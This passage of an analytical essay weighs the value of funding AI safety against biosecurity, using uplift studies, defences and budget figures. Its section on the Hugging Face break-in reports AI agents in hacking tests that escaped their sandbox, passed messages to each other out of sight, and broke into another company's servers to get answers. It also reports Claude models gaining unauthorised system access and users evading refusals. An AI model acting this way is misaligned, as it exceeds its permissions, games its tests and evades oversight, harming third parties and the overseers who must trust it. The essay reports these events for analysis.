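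Taken literally, the experts' forecasts then implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. Moulange gave a similar figure, 1–2% for an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute surveyed a second group after o3's result, and its median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though a looser definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The second group contained different people, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the first group may have overestimated how much a test score would change the risk, perhaps because being asked about it led them to imagine that it mattered.

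Neither survey measures existential risk. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000, and a fivefold rise in the risk of one doesn't imply a fivefold rise in the risk of extinction. Multiplying Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% by five would also count AI-assisted attacks twice.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A written test can't show whether someone can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments.

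The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 people to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes, too few to measure a small effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

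Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI access came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Most of the 77 forecasters in the institute's second survey had expected AI to do better. Their median prediction was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would finish the core tasks. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

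Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeed, compared with 5% of those without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk then rose to 0.7%, about double, although laboratory success had increased fivefold. This makes sense if most people who could learn to make a virus don't want to, or would fail at a later stage.

The trial's result may already be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in one of the core tasks. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice held the novices back as much as their lack of manual skill did, better models could help them considerably more.

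How much the need for hands-on skill still protects people is disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so a would-be attacker's inexperience is poor protection. Yet 71 of the 76 people without AI failed, despite having eight weeks, a full laboratory and unlimited attempts. They were mostly beginners working alone, though, and someone with a year or a trained partner might do much better.

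### People who already have training

Moulange thinks researchers have paid too much attention to novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit. He expects AI to help most when people have real skill but still lack some of what they need. A complete beginner may fail however good the advice is, and a state weapons programme may not need it. In Anthropic's studies of biologists with doctorates, he said, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave little uplift, Claude 4 Opus gave a meaningful amount, and Claude 4.5 Opus came close to a threshold the company had set in advance.

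Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons at King's College London, holds a similar view. She says that AI amplifies existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report of a Guardian article.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment uses two thresholds. A model at the lower threshold could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached this level. A model at the higher threshold could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this because it has few original ideas, shows poor judgement, and tends to make mistakes that only experts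 catch.

In the tests behind this decision, biology experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in the expert's knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert gave a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Of three chemistry experts, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0.

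In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to devise protection against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. A model that helps a generalist do a specialist's work is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

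These are a company's judgements about its own product, based on the opinions of a few experts. They are compatible with the 2025 trial, which tested older models on beginners. The higher threshold matters more for existential risk because known pathogens are much less likely than new ones to threaten civilisation. On Anthropic's evidence, AI already helps trained people work faster but doesn't yet supply the rare expertise that the worst attacks would need.

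### Why attacks are rare

Many people who have worked in laboratories think this debate is framed wrongly. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why attacks are so rare. She counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

Biological weapons are hard to make, and they are bad weapons for almost any ordinary purpose. An attacker can't aim a virus, choose when it spreads, or vaccinate their own side without people noticing. A bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. Olvera accepts that AI makes some steps towards a biological weapon easier, including planning and buying supplies, but it makes bombs and cyberattacks easier too. If every weapon gets easier to use, an attacker has little new reason to choose a pathogen.

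This argument is persuasive when applied to terrorists and governments with limited aims, but weaker for the attackers who matter most to existential risk. Someone who wants to kill everyone has no side to protect and doesn't care where the virus spreads, and an AI system can't catch it. Such people have been extremely rare, which explains much of the good record so far, but that record is almost no evidence of what a hostile AI system would choose.

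The practitioners also disagree about how many Americans have the skills and equipment to misuse viral genomes. Two of them gave estimates, which range from under a hundred to tens of thousands. AI that trains even a few hundred more people could multiply the danger several times if the low figure is right, but would add little if tens of thousands of people can already do it and choose not to.

Olvera's list of possible changes includes laboratory robots, which would reduce the skill an attacker needs, and economic upheaval, which might make more people want to do harm. Advanced AI could contribute to both.

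People could also cause a pandemic by accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will lead more people, including hobbyists and those in poorly funded laboratories, to attempt ambitious experiments, which may increase accidents. Olvera's explanation for the rarity of attacks depends on motive, so it gives no reason to expect accidents to be rare.

### Which AI safety work prevents pandemics

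People who favour AI safety can answer the opportunity-cost argument by pointing to this overlap. If AI makes pandemics more likely, then making AI safer prevents pandemics, and nobody has to leave the field to do that work. The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey gives this some support. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%, eliminating nearly nine-tenths of the increase attributed to AI.

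However, those safeguards combined several measures. AI companies would have to protect their models against users who try to get round the restrictions, and keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Governments would also have to require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These checks are ordinary biosecurity work, so AI safety work wouldn't account for the whole reduction.

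Most AI safety research has a different purpose. The table gives a rough judgement of how several kinds of work address each route to an engineered pandemic.

| Work | Attack without AI | AI-assisted attack | AI takeover using a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse, and monitoring users | None | Helps, for closed models | Little |
| Protecting model weights from theft | None | Helps, for closed models | Some |
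| Alignment and control of AI systems | None | Little | Helps |
| Checking DNA orders | Helps | Helps | Helps, if the AI has to buy DNA |
| Masks, clean air and detection | Helps | Helps | Some |

Alignment research does little to stop human attackers, because they want a model that follows instructions. A perfectly obedient model would help someone build a bioweapon unless developers also trained it to refuse. Tests that measure dangerous abilities, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, help prevent attacks only if someone acts on the results.

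If we split Cotra's figures as before, someone working on model safeguards addresses the 1 point of risk from AI-assisted attacks and very little of the 25 points from AI. They should compare that 1 point with the 2 points that mask-makers address, and account for how many people already do each job. The size of the risk from AI takeover is not a good reason to work on safeguards.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company banned the accounts. Digi24 adds that some users got around the restrictions after Claude refused them, and that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Monitoring therefore catches some worrying work, but outsiders cannot tell how much it misses or whether these scientists meant any harm.

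GovAI suggests that companies could require proof that a user's laboratory meets safety standards before giving the user access to a model with high-risk biological abilities. This safeguard would also help against accidents.

### What open weights change

Model safeguards work best when the developer runs the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy, and the developer can't see their requests or close their account. Users can also undo the model's training to refuse, and the developer can't take the copies back. In *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, public health researcher David Heslop describes companies' safeguards as only a first line of defence and wants governments to control laboratory materials and equipment as well.

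Moulange thinks leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start is more promising. He estimates that overcoming this now takes hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing, but he expects the effective computing a dollar buys to grow about tenfold each year, which would cut the cost to thousands of dollars within two years. He suggests that the field work for 12 months on the best possible safeguards for open models, then put its resources elsewhere if they fail. Most specialised AI tools for biology are already open, so this debate comes too late for them.

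The main benefit of safeguards on closed models may therefore be delay. If open models reach a dangerous level of ability a year after closed ones, perfect safeguards on every closed model would delay the danger by a year. That year is useful mainly if somebody spends it building mask factories.

The 0.4% forecast also assumed that the most capable models would stay closed. If developers keep publishing powerful open models, safeguards should reduce the risk by less, and more of the reduction would have to come from checks on DNA orders.

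### Defences against any attacker

People who favour biosecurity argue that the overlap supports their cause instead. A mask filters a virus whether a terrorist, a government or an AI system released it, so most of Snyder-Beattie's four-part plan doesn't depend on predicting the attacker. Checks on DNA orders work against nearly as many kinds of attacker. Moulange's former think tank found that compulsory checks would be worth their cost even if only Britain required them. The United States has since introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to an article in *Science* listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

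Moulange also wants vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses, such as all influenzas or all coronaviruses. Several are in the later stages of clinical trials. Governments could give them to essential workers before an attack, so an attacker would gain less from a new strain.

People worried about AI takeover usually reply that none of this would stop a superintelligence. Moulange thinks this skips too many steps, because an AI system would still need DNA, a laboratory, equipment and probably people, and defenders can make each of these harder to get. Wiblin added that AI may improve gradually, in which case a hostile system might be only somewhat more capable than the people and other AI systems working against it. Extra protection could then determine whether an attack succeeds.

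Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. The example's assumption that pathogens account for a tenth of AI risk is therefore a guess. That share could be far too high if a hostile system would be more likely to use cyberattacks or political influence, and better defences against disease would push it towards those methods.

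Some new projects belong to both fields. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will try to prevent people from using AI to build biological weapons. It has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Anyone comparing spending on AI safety and biosecurity has to decide how to count this money, and counting it under both would make both fields look better funded than they are.

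The comparison depends heavily on how well biological defences would work against an AI system. In the example at the start, AI safety has 1,100 people and biosecurity has 100. If AI safety gets full credit for preventing AI-assisted attacks, the next person does more in biosecurity as long as biological defences are at least 15% as effective against an AI system's pathogens as against a person's. If 50 of the AI safety staff are counted as biosecurity workers instead, and AI safety loses the credit for their work, that threshold rises to about 63%. Masks could plausibly be 15% as effective against a hostile AI, but 63% is much less plausible because the AI could switch to other weapons.

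## Whether AI companies now pay for safety themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised money to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab and also pay for work on the safety of their own models. Donors who want to fund what others won't have to take that spending into account. Simnegar was thinking of gaps left by large philanthropic funders, but a gift can also replace a company's money. A donor who pays for a safety project that OpenAI would otherwise have funded has in effect given OpenAI that money. This became a more serious worry in the summer of 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company.

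### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. One test, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They exploited flaws in a service for installing software, which gave them internet access and a place to leave messages for each other. They then looked for answers elsewhere, and from 10 July they used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

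OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Another research grant from an outside donor would not have fixed this, because part of the problem was that OpenAI did not use safety work it had already paid for.

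OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It described the cost and delay as significant but gave no dollar figure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the closest substitute, reporting that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. At that rate, monitoring $1 billion worth of computing would cost about $200 million, more than the $110–130 million philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024.

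On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. But its largest known transfer of staff had started in April, before any of this became public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards. That is more people than Snyder-Beattie counts working full-time on the worst biological threats. Customers want reliability and privacy for ordinary reasons, though, so not all of the 150 were working on AI safety in the sense that matters here.

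There is also evidence that companies' commitment may not last. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in late July, just after the break-in, OpenAI broke up the team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that the market never rewarded safety, and that competition and stock market listings will soon remove what influence safety advocates still have. If that's right, companies will do less of the safety work and so displace fewer donations.

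### How a donation can replace company money

A 2026 essay on the effective altruism movement's online forum argues that companies' commercial interests determine how much safety work they do. A model that causes harm can damage the company's brand and bring lawsuits or regulation, so the company has a reason to pay for safety. It will increase its safety spending until another dollar of it earns no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable.

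Suppose a company would fund research on monitoring its agents until the total reached $100 million. If donors supply $10 million of equally useful research, the company spends only $90 million. In general, if the company's target is S and donors supply g, the company spends S − g and the total stays at S. Donations add nothing until g is larger than S.

Real budgets are less exact than this. A company may not know about the donated research, or may not trust it. The research could also reveal a problem that the company then spends more to fix, so that the donation increases the company's spending instead of displacing it. According to the essay, displacement has probably caused few funding mistakes so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to pay for work relevant to existential risk.

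The essay also describes a slower effect that works like a thermostat. After visible accidents, companies, governments and the public become more aware of the risk and respond with more safety work. As that work prevents accidents, awareness fades and people do less of it. So even a donation that adds new safety work at first may add little in the long run, because it prevents some of the accidents that would have led others to act. The essay says, however, that the response can be late and uneven, and treats the Hugging Face break-in as a case where OpenAI's safety work had fallen behind its models' abilities.

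The essay concludes from this reasoning that companies should hold back some methods of controlling AI until the systems become dangerous enough to need them. Visible accidents would be useful while AI systems are still too weak to take over, since they might lead to regulation or a treaty. But nobody knows when the systems will become that dangerous, as the essay concedes, and it also leaves open how long the methods take to put in place. OpenAI had working monitors and still failed to use them where they were needed. A company that planned to turn on its controls at the last moment could easily be late.

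### If companies offset 80 cents in the dollar

Nobody has measured how much company money a donation displaces, so take 80 cents in the dollar as an invented figure. Each donated dollar then adds only 20 cents of safety work. If d is the share displaced, the formula for the next dollar becomes

(1 − d)·p·k/x

and AI safety's value at the margin falls to a fifth of what it was.

This is enough to change the answer for some donors. On Cotra's middle estimates, the risk from AI is 12.5 times the risk from biology, and Open Philanthropy gave AI safety 4.6 times as much money as biosecurity in 2024. If the two fields are equally tractable, the next dollar does about 2.7 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity. But if companies offset 80 cents of each dollar given to AI safety, and nobody offsets gifts to biosecurity, the next dollar does about 1.8 times as much good in biosecurity.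 It does equal good in both fields when companies offset 63 cents.

The company can also spend the 80 cents it saved. If it spends them on more capable models, and each dollar spent that way undoes a quarter of the good that a safety dollar does, the donation has no net benefit. The essay treats this effect as minor because companies' safety budgets are small.

Company spending can make a donation to AI safety less valuable even when the donation displaces none of it. If a company spends $100 million on safety whatever donors do, the field is still more crowded. If that spending doubles the money in AI safety, the next dollar is worth half as much on the logarithmic model. The comparison above counts one philanthropic funder's grants and no company spending, so it may overstate the value of donating to AI safety even before accounting for displacement.

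### What companies leave to others

A common reply is that companies pay for whatever protects their products, which may not be what prevents an AI takeover. OpenAI's largest announced commitment fits this description. In September 2026 it promised $1 billion in support for organisations that defend critical services such as water utilities and electricity grids, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The support is subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, plus training and technical help. It may prevent much ordinary hacking, but it doesn't replace a donor's grant for alignment research.

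The reply is less convincing about the work that followed the break-in. Agents that escape a sealed test, coordinate in secret and seize other computers behave much as people fear a hostile AI would, though on a small scale and to get a test score. Better isolation and monitoring should help against both such agents and a hostile AI. OpenAI is also training its agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. A donor who wants to fund such research has reason to worry about displacement.

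Companies have much less reason to pay for protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model causes no accidents until it is too late, but they still do some of this work. Anthropic found in the spring that some of its training runs had accidentally used the models' written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because that might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Although no public accident had forced it to act, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and found problems in more than a tenth of the environments.

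According to the essay, donors should look to policy advocacy, ways to verify an AI treaty, and ambitious alignment research that would be useful only for far more capable systems. Companies are unlikely to pay campaigners who want to restrict them. It is less clear whether they would fund treaty verification. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace, and the company might one day help pay for one.

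Advocacy can also fail if companies respond with more lobbying of their own. The essay's response is that this at least costs them money, that the public distrusts technology companies, and that campaigners with a plan ready could have great influence after a serious accident. The last point has some support from the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in made politicians easier to interest, though their interest may not lead to legislation.

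These points lead the essay to favor moving money from one part of AI safety to another, not to biosecurity. A donor who accepts all of them can still give every dollar to AI. An argument for pandemic work based on displacement has to compare biosecurity with the AI projects that companies won't fund. On the figures above, an AI project with no displacement beats biosecurity if it does more than 37% as much good per dollar as AI safety work in general would do without displacement. Someone who thinks advocacy is nearly hopeless and ambitious research is unlikely to succeed may put such projects below that threshold.

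Workers face a similar problem. The essay argues that a person doing commercially useful safety work at an AI company adds little, because the company would have hired someone else. It makes an exception for people who care about the worst outcomes, since they may stop a company from merely covering up a problem. An engineer who maintains test environments and could be replaced by someone just as good therefore has more reason to consider the mask project than a researcher who regularly persuades managers to delay a release.

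### Who else pays for biosecurity

In biosecurity, the money a donor might displace comes mainly from governments. For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting $361 million, or about 36%, from the budget of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds medicines and vaccines for emergencies. It also proposed taking $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys the finished products, and halving the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress rejected nearly all of these cuts and gave BARDA and BioShield slightly more money than before. But the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., withdrew $500 million from a BARDA programme for mRNA vaccines.

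A donor who had rushed to replace BARDA's money would have paid for work that Congress then funded anyway. This is the same kind of displacement as in AI safety, and it is a reason for donors to wait until a budget has passed or to choose work that no agency is considering.

American biodefence spending has also worked like the essay's thermostat. After the anthrax letters of 2001, federal funding rose from about $700 million that year to about $4 billion in 2002 and nearly $8 billion in 2005. Much of the money went on anthrax, and a congressional investigation in 2021 found that nearly half of the national stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone on one company's anthrax vaccine. Governments had prepared for the attack that had just happened, and their reaction to COVID-19, as Ord observed, was even weaker. A donor who pays for masks and clean air, which aren't tied to any one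 disease, is therefore less likely to be paying for something a government would have funded anyway, unless a government was about to buy the same masks.

Private investors have started to fund biosecurity too. Valthos, which wants to supply governments with software for dealing with biological threats, has raised $30 million. Red Queen Bio has raised $15 million to design treatments against bioterrorism, and Aclid has raised $4 million to check orders for synthetic DNA. Aclid can sell to DNA manufacturers, but the obvious customer for the other two is the government, whose budgets are unpredictable. Their investors are partly betting that an attack or another pandemic will make it spend. A philanthropist who pays for drug design may be funding work that these investors would have funded anyway, but they have little to gain from a stockpile of masks that nobody may ever need.

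The table repeats the earlier comparison with displacement in both fields. All the percentages are invented.

| Share of a gift to AI safety displaced | If nobody offsets gifts to biosecurity | If others offset half of each gift to biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI safety, by 2.7 times | AI safety, by 5.4 times |
| 50% | AI safety, by 1.4 times | AI safety, by 2.7 times |
| 80% | Biosecurity, by 1.8 times | AI safety, by 1.1 times |
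| 95% | Biosecurity, by 7.4 times | Biosecurity, by 3.7 times |

A deduction of half for displacement seems too high for masks and could be too low for vaccines. A donor who counts displacement against AI safety should at least make the same deduction for pandemic work.

### Gifts large enough to change the comparison

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company, could soon matter more than any of these budgets. Newsday reports that it has committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, with no timetable. *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the first resilience grants in June 2026, worth more than $130 million. They cover four areas, including the safety of AI models and defence against engineered pandemics. The foundation's *Resilience in the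 age of AI* prioritises biological defences that work against any pathogen, the approach Snyder-Beattie favours.

Much of the $25 billion will go to neither field. The foundation had already announced $100 million for life sciences (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). In September it added more than $125 million for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen 2026, *Public Data for Health*). Still, if a tenth of the total went to AI safety and another tenth to biosecurity over ten years, each would receive $250 million a year.

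Suppose AI safety now gets $120 million a year and biosecurity $26 million, which keeps the ratio at 4.6. If each got another $250 million, they would have $370 million and $276 million, a ratio of only 1.3. The next dollar would then do about nine times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity, because the new money would have multiplied biosecurity's budget by more than ten and AI safety's by about three.

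Donations from Anthropic's employees could shift the comparison toward biosecurity. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give staff who own shares money they could donate. If Anthropic's staff gave $250 million a year to AI safety and the foundation gave nothing to either field, AI safety would have about 14 times as much money as biosecurity, and the next dollar would do slightly more good in biosecurity. A donor choosing between the two in 2026 therefore has to guess what much richer donors will do, and may do better to ask them before giving.

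AI companies also help biosecurity directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that lets approved developers and American government partners use the company's GPT-Rosalind model for biodefence. OpenAI has also given a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, for a system to share information about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*. Access to a model can help researchers design vaccines, but it doesn't provide physical supplies such as stockpiles of masks.

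### Whether there is a single budget

All these comparisons assume that the two causes share a single budget. One writer on AI safety objected to the claim that existential risk is a distraction from AI's present harms, because by the same logic every cause would distract from every other, and climate change would be a distraction from obesity. This writer's natural response to people working on nuclear disarmament is to thank them.

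The same writer accepts that a particular person deciding on a donation or a career does face this choice. A reader went further and imagined a government that spends billions rescuing one man from Mars while it neglects cheaper ways of saving lives. Somebody clearly should object to that, because the government controls all the money and could move it. By contrast, if Anthropic hadn't needed the 150 engineers for security, they would have gone back to building products, not moved to making masks.

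Governments can also increase the total budget for reducing these risks. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the United States should spend much more on nuclear war, pandemics and AI together, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They estimate that a set of programmes costing less than $400 billion over a decade would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

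The calculation uses the standard methods of US government agencies. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine of them, and the programmes would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

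The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and the result depends on it. At 0.06 points, the benefit would be about $388 billion, slightly less than the $400 billion ceiling. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is closer to the truth.

Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion. AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion and nuclear programmes about the same, which leaves roughly $300 billion for biological defences such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring. Biology gets the most because there is more to buy, not because they think pandemics are the larger danger. They start from Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. On the same valuation, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. They argue separately that the biological programmes are worth their cost even if they only make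 pandemics like COVID-19 a fifth less likely.

If both programmes pass that test, the government should pay for both, and it doesn't have to decide which does more good per dollar. This is a good answer to anyone who tells Congress to move money from AI safety to biosecurity. But a donor with $10,000 or a graduate choosing a first job still has to choose between the two causes, because neither can borrow or raise taxes to do everything worthwhile. Campaigners can increase the budget if they win, but until then they have to decide which bill to spend money on and raise in meetings.

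The OpenAI Foundation comes closest to having the single budget that the argument assumes. Its resilience programme funds AI model safety and biosecurity from the same commitment, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba is in charge of both. He can move a grant from one to the other, which no government department or AI safety team can do.
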